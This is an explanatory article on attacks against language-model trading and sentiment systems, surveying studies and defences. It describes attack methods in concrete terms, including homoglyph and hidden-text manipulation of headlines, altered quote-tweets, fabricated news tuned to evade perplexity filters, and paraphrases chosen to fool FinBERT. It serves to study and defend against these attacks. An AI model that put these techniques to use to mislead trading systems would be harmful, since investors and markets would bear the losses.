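The 99% failure rate is for homoglyphs, and the lower rate is for hidden text. The changes in return cover the whole 14 months. On $1 million, the mean loss from homoglyphs is $36,700. Rizvani and colleagues point out that the system still made a profit on average, so its owners would have little reason to suspect an attack.

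Lost information alone can hardly explain the size of the losses. The average homoglyph attack removed one stock's news for one day, yet it lowered the return by about a third of the gain from news on all ten stocks over 14 months. A changed trade also changes how much money is available for later trades, so the attacked and unattacked runs diverge. The worst homoglyph result came from attacking Tesla on 28 February 2024, but attacking Nvidia one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. Part of the average loss may reflect luck in the unattacked run, which almost any disturbance would have made worse.

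The attacker in this experiment also needs more access than a social media account. Rizvani and colleagues consider a rogue editor, someone who intercepts the news on its way to the system, or, less plausibly, a vendor insider. Someone who can only add posts gains nothing by disguising a company's name, because the system would then ignore that post. They could still disguise other words to get a post past a filter, which is a good reason to clean posts before filtering them.

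### How ten language models coped

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the test with nine other language models in mid-2025. The last column gives the average size of the change in return, whether up or down.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, before and after homoglyphs | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Change in return from homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% → 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 points |
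| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 points |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% → 12.8% | 84.0% | 4.0 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 points |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% → 46.4% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% → 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 points |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 94.4% → 35.7% | 80.7% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 89.4% → 14.1% | 46.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 points |
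| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 91.3% → 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 points |

OpenAI's o3 still matched 88.4% of the altered headlines. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning, which let it recognise the Cyrillic letters and in effect clean the headline itself. But o3 Pro also reasons, and it matched only 46.4%, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. o3 did less well against hidden text, where the clause reversed its reading of 40% of headlines. Its average confidence also rose after the attack, so an operator who watches for low confidence would miss many of these errors.

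Without an attack, o3 earned 2.4 points less than FinBERT in a single backtest. This is weak evidence that o3, the more resistant model, is less profitable, because altering one stock's headlines on one day changed FinBERT's return by 4.5 points on average. Taking the averages at face value, o3 would be the better choice only if the chance of one such homoglyph attack in 14 months were above about 75%.

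The effect of hidden text on returns is also hard to interpret. The hidden clause reversed GPT-4o mini's reading about half as often as o3 Pro's, yet GPT-4o mini's return changed more, by 3.6 points compared with 2.4 for o3 Pro.

### What cleaning achieved, and who does it

An operator can clean a vulnerable model's input instead of replacing the model. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters before the system matches a headline to a stock. It stopped their homoglyph attack every time and took less than 0.1 seconds per headline on an ordinary computer. That delay doesn't matter to a system that trades once a day.

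The perfect score is little evidence of how well the program would handle other attacks, because the program reverses the same table of letters that the researchers used to make this one. This is a test against a fixed attack, as described in the previous section. The program also does nothing about hidden text.

Tests outside finance suggest that removing invisible characters works almost perfectly. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, inserting zero-width characters left the text with no three-character sequences in common with the original. Cleaning restored 97% of documents exactly, and the other 3% differed only because NFKC normalization had also changed unusual characters in the original. An attacker who knows about this step can't get around it by choosing a different zero-width character, provided the cleaner removes them all.

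*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports better results from cleaning only the text the detector had to judge than from cleaning its training text as well, because the training text contained attacked examples from which the detector could learn. A trading model trained on ordinary headlines has few such examples to lose, so this result is no reason to avoid cleaning its training data.

Operators can't assume that someone else has already cleaned the text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages with invisible characters and homoglyphs over SMS and its successor RCS. Both kinds arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

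The tools that traders use to collect news also do little cleaning. Rizvani and colleagues checked the default behaviour, as of mid-2025, of four popular programs for extracting text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four normalised Unicode. By default, the trading platforms QuantConnect, OpenBB and Backtrader didn't do enough cleaning to stop either attack. The researchers informed the platforms' maintainers in September 2025. Operators can add a cleaning step to any of these tools.

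Rizvani and colleagues also invited 83 finance professionals to take a survey. The 27 who responded were mostly from asset managers and hedge funds, and 24 of them found it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The question covered manipulated news in general, which would include plainly written false stories. When asked who prepares news for their models, 16 named data providers, 10 an in-house team and 8 a shared responsibility (they could choose several). Each side could easily assume that the other does the cleaning, and Rizvani and colleagues do not know whether vendors such as Refinitiv do any. They recommend that vendors disclose their policies. Until then, an operator can clean everything again, since a well-designed cleaner leaves clean text unchanged.

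### Hard cases

Rizvani and colleagues give the example "Goog|e", in which a vertical bar replaces the l. The mixed-script test misses it because punctuation and digits belong to no particular script. Replacing every bar with an l would damage genuine headlines, such as one the researchers found in Refinitiv's data that uses a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software". The comparison method handles both cases if the operator's table includes the bar. The program restores "Goog|e" because it matches the skeleton of a company name, but leaves the bar after "Morgan" unchanged because it stands alone.

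Spelling correction would catch "Goog|e" too, but it is riskier because a general spell-checker could change the company name Lyft to "lift". It is safer to correct only words one character away from a name on the trading list, and to leave out short ticker symbols, because many of them differ from another company's by a single letter.

In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the developer paultendo compared small images of characters and found hundreds of look-alikes that the Unicode Consortium's table omits. Nearly half are vertical strokes that resemble l, i or j, so names with many of these letters, such as Eli Lilly, are more exposed. Only 21 pairs scored high enough to be nearly indistinguishable, but an attacker needs just one of them to disguise a company's name.

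An operator with an English-language feed can avoid having to keep up with new lookalike characters by listing the characters to accept instead of those to replace. The cleaner then flags any word containing a character other than basic Latin letters, digits, common punctuation and a few extras such as accented letters and currency signs. Attackers can still use substitutions like a vertical bar or the digit 1 in place of a letter, but these are few enough to list.

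All three letters of Exxon Mobil's ticker, XOM, have Cyrillic look-alikes. If the ticker is written entirely in Cyrillic, a test that checks each word for mixed scripts will miss it, but the look-alike table still converts it to Latin letters. The cleaner could also flag any Cyrillic word in an English headline, though this would also flag genuine foreign names. Even words that mix scripts can be genuine, and the Unicode Consortium lists "Toys-Я-Us" as an example. The cleaner should therefore mark flagged words for a closer look rather than delete them.

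An attacker can hide text from readers while leaving it technically visible, by setting its size to zero or giving it the colour of the background. Rizvani and colleagues note that a common method for extracting visible text removes passages marked as not displayed but keeps text of size zero. A check for text that exactly matches the background would miss a very slightly different colour. To catch these cases, the cleaner would have to work out the final size, colour and position of every passage, as a browser does. It is simpler to take the headline from a plain-text field, if the vendor offers one, and to treat any remaining formatting as suspicious.

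Another option is to render the page in a browser and read the image with optical character recognition (OCR). In principle this deals with both hidden text and homoglyphs, because OCR reads the shapes a person would see. Rizvani and colleagues mention the idea but cite *When Vision Fails*, a 2025 study by Boucher and colleagues of text attacks on OCR, as evidence that it isn't very reliable. *Invisible Threats* adds that someone who has tampered with an OCR model can make it insert invisible characters, so its output needs cleaning too. OCR is probably more useful as a check on the extracted text, since a substantial difference between the two indicates an error or an attack.

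Cleaning can damage genuine text. NFKC turns the fraction ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so a headline about a 3¼% bond would appear to describe a 31/4% bond. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFKC for names and a milder form, NFC, for general text. A trading system can follow this advice by using NFKC only on the copy it searches for company names, and giving the sentiment model a copy with the fractions intact.

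Removing every zero-width character is safe for most English text but not for every language. In one of the Consortium's Persian examples, the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width character and "names" without it. An operator can measure such damage with little effort by running the cleaner over old, unmanipulated headlines and reading the ones it changes.

### Ordinary words pass through unchanged

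Cleaning compares what a program receives with what a person would see, so it can only help when the two differ. In the tweet about BHP from Xie and colleagues' study, the attack replaced "filled" with "exercised". Both words are correctly spelled in ordinary Latin letters, so neither a look-alike table nor a spell-checker would change "exercised" back to "filled". A defence against such swaps has to address how the model interprets words.

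A fabricated claim can be written entirely in basic English characters. Every Unicode normalisation form leaves these characters unchanged, so the model receives the same text with or without the cleaner.

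## Filtering out suspicious posts and accounts

Filtering means dropping a post, or giving it less weight, because it looks suspicious. A filter can use the post's wording, its similarity to other posts, the account that posted it, or signs that several accounts are working together.

In StockNet, an operator could down-weight a suspicious post by reducing its share of the weighted sum that represents the day's tweets. An agent built on a language model has no such weights, because it reads its feed as one text. Its operator has to drop the post, let it through, or attach a warning, which some models seem to ignore.

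Most systems already filter for relevance, but a relevant post can still be dishonest. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a language model rated each article's relevance to the forecasting question from 1 to 6. Fabricated articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, because the attacker had written the fabricated ones for that question. A stricter version of the forecaster kept five articles instead of ten, but the average number of fabricated articles fell only from 4.1 to 3.7, so the stricter filter mostly removed genuine news.

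### Near-copies of genuine tweets

The quote-tweet attack adds a copy of a genuine tweet with one word changed. A filter could remove such copies using near-duplicate detection, which measures how much two texts overlap. A test for identical text would miss the altered tweet.

One method splits each tweet into every run of k consecutive words and divides the number of runs that the two tweets share by the number of different runs in both together. The result is their Jaccard similarity. If a tweet has n words, all different, and an attacker replaces one that isn't near either end, the similarity is

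J = (n − 2k + 1) / (n + 1)

The altered copy of the 16-word BHP tweet is 88% similar to the original when the program compares single words, 76% when it compares pairs and 65% when it compares runs of three. With a threshold of 80%, the program would catch the copy only if it compared single words.

Another common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) describes a program that treats two tweets as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.8, and keeps only one. Using simple word counts, the altered BHP tweet has a similarity of 15/16, or 0.94, to the original. For any tweet of six or more different words, changing one word would leave the similarity above the threshold.

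Comparing every pair of texts is too slow for very large collections, so programs use similarity hashing. MinHash, for example, gives every run of words a pseudo-random number and records the smallest one in each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so a program can estimate the similarity by repeating this with different random numbers and counting how often the smallest numbers match. StockNet hardly needs hashing, because it uses at most 40 tweets per company per day, which make at most 780 pairs.

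A program can also use a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do this and tested it on altered Wikipedia passages. For English, it ranked the correct original first 98.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for MinHash. The alterations were much larger than a one-word change, affecting up to a quarter of the words and characters as well as whole sentences. MinHash also did poorly on short texts, which is a concern for tweets. But the test did not measure how often each method would mistake two independent tweets for copies.

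That mistake is likely if the embedding mainly captures meaning, because many people report the same event in their own words. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of Indian accounts that had spread misinformation on X, rejected clustering methods without an explicit distance limit because they grouped tweets that were on the same subject but weren't copies. With stricter clustering, the lowest similarity within any group was 0.91.

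When the program finds a pair, it should keep the earlier tweet. If it kept the altered copy and dropped the original, it would turn an added-post attack into an edited-post attack, which worked markedly better on StockNet. Keeping the earlier tweet only works if the original is in the collection, and an attacker could copy a tweet from the day before or one that never mentioned the ticker. The program should therefore compare each new post with several days of tweets, including those that the relevance filter rejected.

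Removing copies also discards a lot of genuine activity. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, collected about 9 million tweets about US stocks in 2017, of which 22% were retweets. Repetition can show how much attention a story is getting. *Graph-based Method for Summarized Storyline Generation in Twitter* (2015) uses it to judge importance and discards tweets that nobody repeated. An operator could keep one copy of the text and give the model the number of copies separately, although an attacker could inflate that number.

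A filter that keeps only the earliest of several near-identical posts would drop corrections. For example, a news agency might report that a company's profit rose by 11%, then post the same sentence with "rose" changed to "fell". The operator could exempt pairs that differ in a number, a negation or a direction, but this would also let through an attacker who reverses a genuine report, so exempted posts need to be fact-checked.

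Nobody seems to have published a test of near-duplicate removal against the quote-tweet attack. It ought to work well against the version in Xie and colleagues' main test, where every added tweet differed by one word from an original in the same day's feed. An attacker would have to change four of the BHP copy's 16 words to bring its cosine similarity below 0.8. That is possible, but four clumsy synonyms would make the tweet easier to recognise as odd. The attacker could also write a tweet from scratch, which would leave no original to match.

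### Unnatural wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 9 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

A clumsy synonym such as "exercised in" should raise a text's perplexity. Text written by a language model tends to have low perplexity, because the model usually picks likely words. A filter can therefore flag unusually high perplexity to catch word substitution, or unusually low perplexity to catch machine-written news.

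Lu and Zhang tested the second kind of filter in *The Corroboration Illusion*. Their fabricated articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that removed 5% of genuine articles also removed every fabricated one. The filter still removed 92% of the fabricated articles when a different language model calculated the scores.

Changing a setting on the generator so that it chose less predictable words raised the median to 5.8, and the filter then caught only 31% of the articles. Those that got through flipped 67% of forecasts, compared with 75% with no filter, so a trivial change by the attacker removed most of the protection.

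The filter would probably do worse on tweets even without that change. Lu and Zhang's articles were 350 to 500 words long, while a tweet's perplexity is averaged over far fewer words. Genuine tweets also contain slang, abbreviations and tickers that could make their scores vary widely. As more companies use language models to write announcements, low perplexity will become a weaker sign of fabrication.

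Word frequency is a more specific clue to word substitution. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Their detector, FGWS, reverses this. It replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if

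f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

where X is the original text, X′ is the version with common words, and f(·)_y is the classifier's confidence in its first answer, y. The threshold γ controls the false-positive rate.

In one example, an attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a positive film review, and the classifier labelled it negative. FGWS restored both original words, and the classifier's confidence that the review was positive returned to 99.9%.

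Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS on two sets of film reviews, IMDb and the shorter SST-2, with the language model RoBERTa as the classifier. They compared it with DISP, an earlier detector that uses one neural network to spot altered words and another to restore them. The table shows results for the two stronger attacks. One uses a genetic search to recombine the most damaging replacements, and the other begins by replacing the words that matter most to the prediction.

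| Reviews and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after FGWS | Attacks FGWS detects | Attacks DISP detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, genetic search | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 70.4% |
| IMDb, important words first | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 66.2% |
| SST-2, genetic search | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| SST-2, important words first | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 59.6% |

Both detectors wrongly flagged about 9% of unaltered IMDb reviews and 11 to 12% of those in SST-2. SST-2 is probably the better guide to tweets, because its texts are also short.

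The method also suits a film-review classifier better than a stock predictor. RoBERTa classified about 94% of reviews correctly and was often very confident, so a sharp fall in confidence was informative. StockNet does only slightly better than guessing, and even random one-word changes flip some of its correct predictions. Replacing rare words in a genuine tweet could therefore easily change the output and trigger a false alarm.

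Financial news often depends on rare words. The BHP tweet contains "demerger", and a program replacing it with a more common word of similar meaning might choose "merger", which means the opposite. But the attack's replacement word, "exercised", is fairly common in finance because traders exercise options, so FGWS might not replace it.

An attacker who knows about FGWS could replace words only with others that are just as common. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer words to choose from. They did not establish whether FGWS could detect the attacks that still worked.

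### Bots and groups of accounts

A filter could also judge a post by the account behind it, using the account's age, followers, posting rate or past behaviour.

Cresci and colleagues studied the accounts behind sudden peaks in stock tweets. Many of these tweets named a well-known company beside several tiny, unrelated ones, mostly traded outside the main exchanges. The researchers call this cashtag piggybacking, after Twitter's name for a dollar sign followed by a ticker. The tweets were probably meant to advertise the tiny companies, but a trading model that searches for tweets by ticker would also count them as tweets about the large company.

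One method for finding bots writes each account's history as a string of letters, such as one letter for a tweet and another for a retweet, and looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar strings. A sophisticated bot may look human on its own, but hundreds of accounts run by the same program tend to act in similar sequences.

The method classed 18,509 of 25,957 accounts (71%) as bots. Nobody knew which accounts really were bots, so this figure is not a detection rate. Twitter later suspended 48% of the accounts classed as bots and 8% of the rest, which gives some support to the method's classifications. On an earlier set of accounts with known labels, the method had an F1 score of 0.97.

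These results came too late to protect a trade. The tweets date from May to September 2017, and Twitter suspended the accounts between November 2017 and May 2018. The analysis was also so demanding that Cresci and colleagues limited it to the 100 largest peaks. An operator could run it regularly to keep a list of bad accounts, but the list would help only against accounts that an attacker reuses.

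A quicker filter could look for the piggybacking itself. Cresci and colleagues measured how mixed the industries of the companies in a tweet were, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). Tweets in the peaks scored higher on average than the collection as a whole and also combined companies of very different sizes. A filter that drops such tweets needs no account history, but it could also drop a genuine summary of the day's biggest price movements. Cresci and colleagues did not test this kind of filter.

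Bots seem to be especially common in cryptocurrency discussions. *Identifying and Analyzing Cryptocurrency Manipulations in Social Media* (2019) reports that most of the highly active accounts tweeting about cryptocurrencies were bots. *BotPercent* (2023), which estimates the share of bots in whole communities, also found them heavily active in cryptocurrency discussions. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites estimates that 9 to 15% of all Twitter users are bots. It also warns that bots, hacked accounts and accounts managed by people overlap too much for detection to be fully reliable.

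Even a perfect bot detector would not reliably separate false posts from genuine ones, because a news agency may use a program to post its genuine headlines and a dishonest trader can type a false one by hand. A filter based on account history would have let through the false tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, which had a long, genuine history.

Other filters look for coordinated accounts, whether or not they are automated. They link accounts that post the same text, mention the same assets or act at the same times, then look for tightly connected groups. The clusters in *Duplicating Deceit* contained 514,958 duplicate tweets from 4,938 accounts, or about 104 per account. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) applies this approach to pump-and-dump schemes, in which people buy an asset, promote it with false statements and sell once the price has risen. It looks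 for synchronised tweets about 25 vulnerable cryptocurrencies.

Some groups announce planned pumps on the messaging service Telegram. *PumpSense* (2026) tested two programs that detect these announcements, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.83. Language models then identified the target currency and exchange with 83 to 91% accuracy. An operator could use such a warning to stop trading the currency, even before a suspicious post reaches the model. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) looks for unusual rises in mentions of a currency and compares them with later price movements. That comparison is useful for research but not for a filter, which has to work before the price moves.

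Breaking news can look like a coordinated campaign. When a company announces a takeover, thousands of people may post nearly the same headline within minutes. A filter that treats this as manipulation would block the news when it is most valuable. A filter that looks for coordinated groups would also miss an attacker who needs only one post, as in Wang and Saxena's tests.

### Detectors of financial fake news

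A fake-news detector uses a story's content to estimate whether it is false. This can work if dishonest writers tend to choose different subjects, words or details from honest ones, and there is some evidence that they do. CU Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* describes a study in which accounting researchers Austin Moss and Betty Liu examined 125,475 articles from sites such as Seeking Alpha, where members of the public write about stocks. Accounting came up in 88% of genuine articles but only 57% of fake ones.

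This difference would make a crude filter. Dropping every article that doesn't discuss accounting would remove 43% of the fakes and 12% of the genuine articles. It would also have missed one of the study's main examples, a false report from 2018, because that report was about accounting. It claimed that the property company Farmland Partners had made up much of its earnings, and the share price fell by over 40% in a day.

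Trained language models can combine many weaker clues. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to recognise false financial claims without looking anything up. The entry's models reached 95.4% accuracy on the public test set and 96.3% on the private one.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*. They built a benchmark from paragraphs of financial news and altered versions of them. In one task, a model must decide whether a single paragraph is false. In the other, it can compare the original with the altered version. The researchers concluded that current models struggle to keep a consistent view of the facts without outside information.

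Training may explain part of the difference. The *Fact4ac* models learned from examples that resembled the test, so they could pick up traces of how the false claims were produced. They could also use context, since a paragraph may contradict itself if someone changes a rise in revenue to a fall but leaves the rest alone. A one-sentence tweet gives a detector much less context. *MFMDQwen* (2026) presents a multilingual detector that did best on six of nine datasets, but a ranking does not measure how many genuine reports it would block.

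### True and false reports with the same words

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter which judges each post by its text alone can't reliably separate false news from true news. Such a filter is a function D(x) that returns 1 to block a text x or 0 to let it through, so it must treat two posts with the same text the same way.

A true report and a false report of the same event can have identical text. For example, a post saying that a company's chief executive was arrested overnight reads the same whether or not the arrest happened. A filter can block the post and risk losing genuine news, or let it through and risk accepting a false report.

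From this they conclude that where true and false reports overlap, a filter can catch more of the false ones only by blocking a comparable share of the true ones. With d for the share of false reports that the filter catches and f for its false-positive rate, the general limit is

d − f ≤ V

where V measures how different the two groups of texts are. It is 0 if every text is equally common among true and false reports, and 1 if no text appears in both groups. At V = 0, a filter that catches 90% of false reports also blocks 90% of true ones.

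The logic is sound, so the argument's strength depends on how large V is. To support their claim of a large overlap, Wang and Saxena took false reports that usually changed their GPT-4o-mini agent's decision and altered one feature of the wording at a time. Removing either the source or the signs of urgency, such as "BREAKING" or "this morning", from a report about an arrested chief executive lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success by 60 to 80%, while length made little difference.

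Genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so a filter that blocked posts with these features would block news the operator wants. The example defence in Wang and Saxena's test harness includes a check for urgent phrasing partly to show this drawback.

However, Wang and Saxena tested each false report on only one stock and ran each version five times, which amounts to little more than one observation. The fall to 0% may therefore not hold for other companies, events or models.

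The edits may also have changed the content as well as the style. Wang and Saxena count "federal investigators" and "trading halt" among the source phrases they removed. But a trading halt, in which the exchange suspends trading in a stock, is a serious event in itself, so an agent might reasonably react less to an arrest without one. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the credibility of a claim from its content.

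Lu and Zhang found no such effect with their news forecaster. Fabricated articles moved its forecasts by the same amount whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. Wang and Saxena suggest that sources influence trading agents but not forecasters. Another possible reason is that Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's label and kept the quotes from officials and analysts, so the articles still sounded well sourced.

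Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their argument covers only filters that judge one item at a time from its text, before anyone checks the claim. It doesn't apply to removing near-duplicates, examining account histories or detecting coordination, which all use information beyond a single item's text. It also doesn't cover checking a claim against independent sources or its supposed issuer.

Even in text alone, false and true stories do not always overlap much. For the accounting test on Moss and Liu's articles, d is 43% and f is 12%, so V is at least 0.31. If half of the claims in the *Fact4ac* test were false, an accuracy of 96.3% would put V at 0.93 or more for that collection. False stories can therefore differ from true ones on average, and a detector can catch many of them.

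But an attacker could make a false story read like real news by changing the company name in a genuine report of an arrest, which would leave almost nothing in the text for a text-only detector to identify as false. Fake-news detectors are therefore more useful against careless or mass-produced stories than against an attacker who imitates real news. If the wording result holds more widely, that attacker will usually have to name a source or describe a specific event, either of which the operator can check.

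## Training on attacked text, and proving that a prediction is stable

A synonym swap uses ordinary words, so it can get through both cleaning and filtering. An operator can also defend the model itself, either by training it on attacked text so that it learns to give the same answer as it would for the original, or by using a method that proves no swap within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. Training usually helps against attacks like those in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that any prediction is stable. A proof does guarantee this, but only for changes within its limit.

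### Training on the worst version of each text

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training does this for the most damaging allowed version of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L( f_θ(x′), y ) ]

θ stands for the parameters, x is a text, y is the right answer, f_θ is the model, and L is the loss, a measure of error. S(x) is the set of altered versions that the model should withstand, such as every version of a tweet with one word replaced by a synonym. The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the version with the highest loss, and the minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters that keep this loss low. A training program alternates between the two, searching for a damaging version of each text and then updating the parameters. The search rarely finds the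 worst version, so training doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand every version in S(x).

For text, S(x) usually takes one of two forms. In the cheaper form, the program makes small shifts to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. It calculates the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the embedding a fixed distance ε that way:

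r = ε · g / ‖g‖

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The gradient's length is 5, so the shift is 0.1 × (3/5, 4/5), or (0.06, 0.08). The loss rises by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A shift of the same size at right angles to the gradient, (0.08, −0.06), would barely change the loss. With 50 numbers per word, as in StockNet, a random shift typically changes the loss about a tenth as much as one along the gradient, so random noise is a weak substitute for the gradient-based shift.

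The shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any real word. An attacker who replaces "filled" with "exercised" moves from one word's numbers to another's, and the distance may be much greater than ε. The other form of adversarial training therefore runs an attack on the training texts and adds the altered sentences to them with their original labels. This is closer to what the model will face, but slower, because each attack may need many runs of the model. It also covers only the kinds of replacement that the attack makes.

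Early results on film reviews show that how well these methods appear to work depends on whether they are tested under attack. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used embedding shifts to cut the error rate on ordinary IMDB reviews, with no attacker, from about 7.4% to 6.2%. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found that normally trained models classified only 8% of IMDB reviews correctly under attack. Adding randomly altered copies to the training data raised this to only 35%.

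### Better forecasts from shifted prices

The best-known use of adversarial training in stock prediction also aimed at accuracy. In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) observed that a stock's price changes all day, so any recorded price is only a sample. A model that fits the exact recorded prices may fail on new ones. They reasoned that training it to give the same answer for slightly different inputs would help.

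Their model reads 11 features calculated from prices, such as the opening price relative to the close, and no text. A recurrent network condenses several days of these features into a vector e, and the last layer computes a score:

ŷ = w·e + b

A positive score predicts a rise and a negative score a fall. The program shifts the vector e instead of the prices and trains on both the original and shifted vectors. Shifting e saves time.

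| Accuracy | StockNet dataset (88 stocks) | KDD17 dataset (50 stocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| Random shifts | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| Adversarial shifts | 57.20% | 53.05% |

The adversarial shifts raised accuracy on the StockNet dataset by 2.3 points, while random shifts raised it by 0.2. The 2.3-point gain is useful for stock prediction, but the full StockNet model, which also reads tweets, was still about one point more accurate.

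These numbers say little about hostile tweets, and the reason is partly mathematical. Because the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the most damaging shift always points straight towards the decision boundary. With y = +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, it changes the result to

y·ŷ_shifted = y·ŷ − ε‖w‖

Training on shifted vectors amounts to requiring a wider safety margin at the last layer. The procedure includes nothing that resembles a misleading word or an extra post.

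Feng and colleagues found that under attack, the normally trained model's accuracy fell about 4.3 times as much, in relative terms, as that of the adversarially trained model. But the attack used the same kind of small internal shift as the adversarial training. They also found that the adversarially trained model's scores spread more widely, from about −0.6 to 0.6 instead of −0.2 to 0.3, and took this as a sign of robustness. On its own, this is a weak sign, because if training doubled w and b, every score would double, but so would the effect of each shift.

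### What resistance cost price-reading models

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, trained models to resist attacks, with much less encouraging results. Their three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes and predict whether the stock will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The attacker is a dishonest or hacked broker, or someone who intercepts the broker's data, and makes tiny changes to the prices the networks receive.

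The attacker has to design the change before seeing the prices it will alter, because the market moves too quickly to design it afterwards. Nehemya and colleagues therefore used old data to find a single pattern of changes that would push almost any later input towards "rise". The changes averaged 0.02% of the share price, or about 3 cents on a $141 share. They made the models predict a rise in over 90% of cases, while random changes of the same size hardly affected how often the models predicted one.

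Nehemya and colleagues then tested two defences under conditions that strongly favoured the defender, who knew the exact attack pattern and how often it appeared. One was a detector for altered data. A simple version that compared each input with its nearest neighbours missed the altered ones. A neural network found more of them but also raised many false alarms, and both versions got worse over the following weeks. The researchers suggest that a detector has to recognise normal market behaviour, which is nearly as hard as predicting the market.

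The other defence was adversarial retraining. When attacked examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of attacked inputs that the model classified as rises fell from over 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%.

Half of the test cases were real rises, so a perfect model would predict a rise 50% of the time. The attack had pushed the rate about 40 percentage points above that. Retraining removed about half of this excess, but also about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Nehemya and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for trading.

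Their third proposal was to buy the same price data from several brokers and discard whatever doesn't match. They did not test this, and they note that it costs money and that honest brokers' data can differ slightly in timing.

Other studies found a smaller loss of accuracy. *RobustFTS* defends price-reading models by combining adversarial training with random noise scaled to the market's volatility and a check for disagreement among several models. Together, these defences raised the share of predictions that withstood attack from 12.4% to 73.2%, while the error on clean data grew by only 2%. One difference is that its adversarial training uses only changes that could plausibly occur in a market.

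The closest good result for text comes from lending. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) studied models that read borrowers' descriptions of their loans on peer-to-peer platforms. Small changes to the text that kept its meaning could substantially alter a model's output, and adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing their predictive performance.

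Adversarial training also suits credit scoring better than trading on tweets. A borrower writes the whole loan description, so an attack that rewords it is realistic, and rewording it doesn't change the loan. A tweet is much more loosely connected to the next day's price. If that price rose for some unrelated reason, adversarial training would teach the model to predict a rise from the tweet and from every reworded version of it. A model like StockNet may therefore lose more accuracy than a credit-scoring model would, although nobody seems to have measured this.

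### Rewording that fools FinBERT

The sentiment model FinBERT labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral according to what it means for investors, so a reworded sentence should normally keep its label. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, tested whether FinBERT and the larger model FinGPT give reworded sentences the same label.

The blogger tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the method and results in the 2026 journal version. For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases. A program then ranks them by a ratio:

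similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the target model

A high ratio means that GPT-4o represents the two sentences as nearly the same while the target represents them as quite different. The program tries only the three highest-ranked paraphrases, after GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is unchanged. The attack needs the target's embeddings but no gradients. The embeddings are easy to get for FinBERT, which anyone can download, but much harder to get for a fund's private model.

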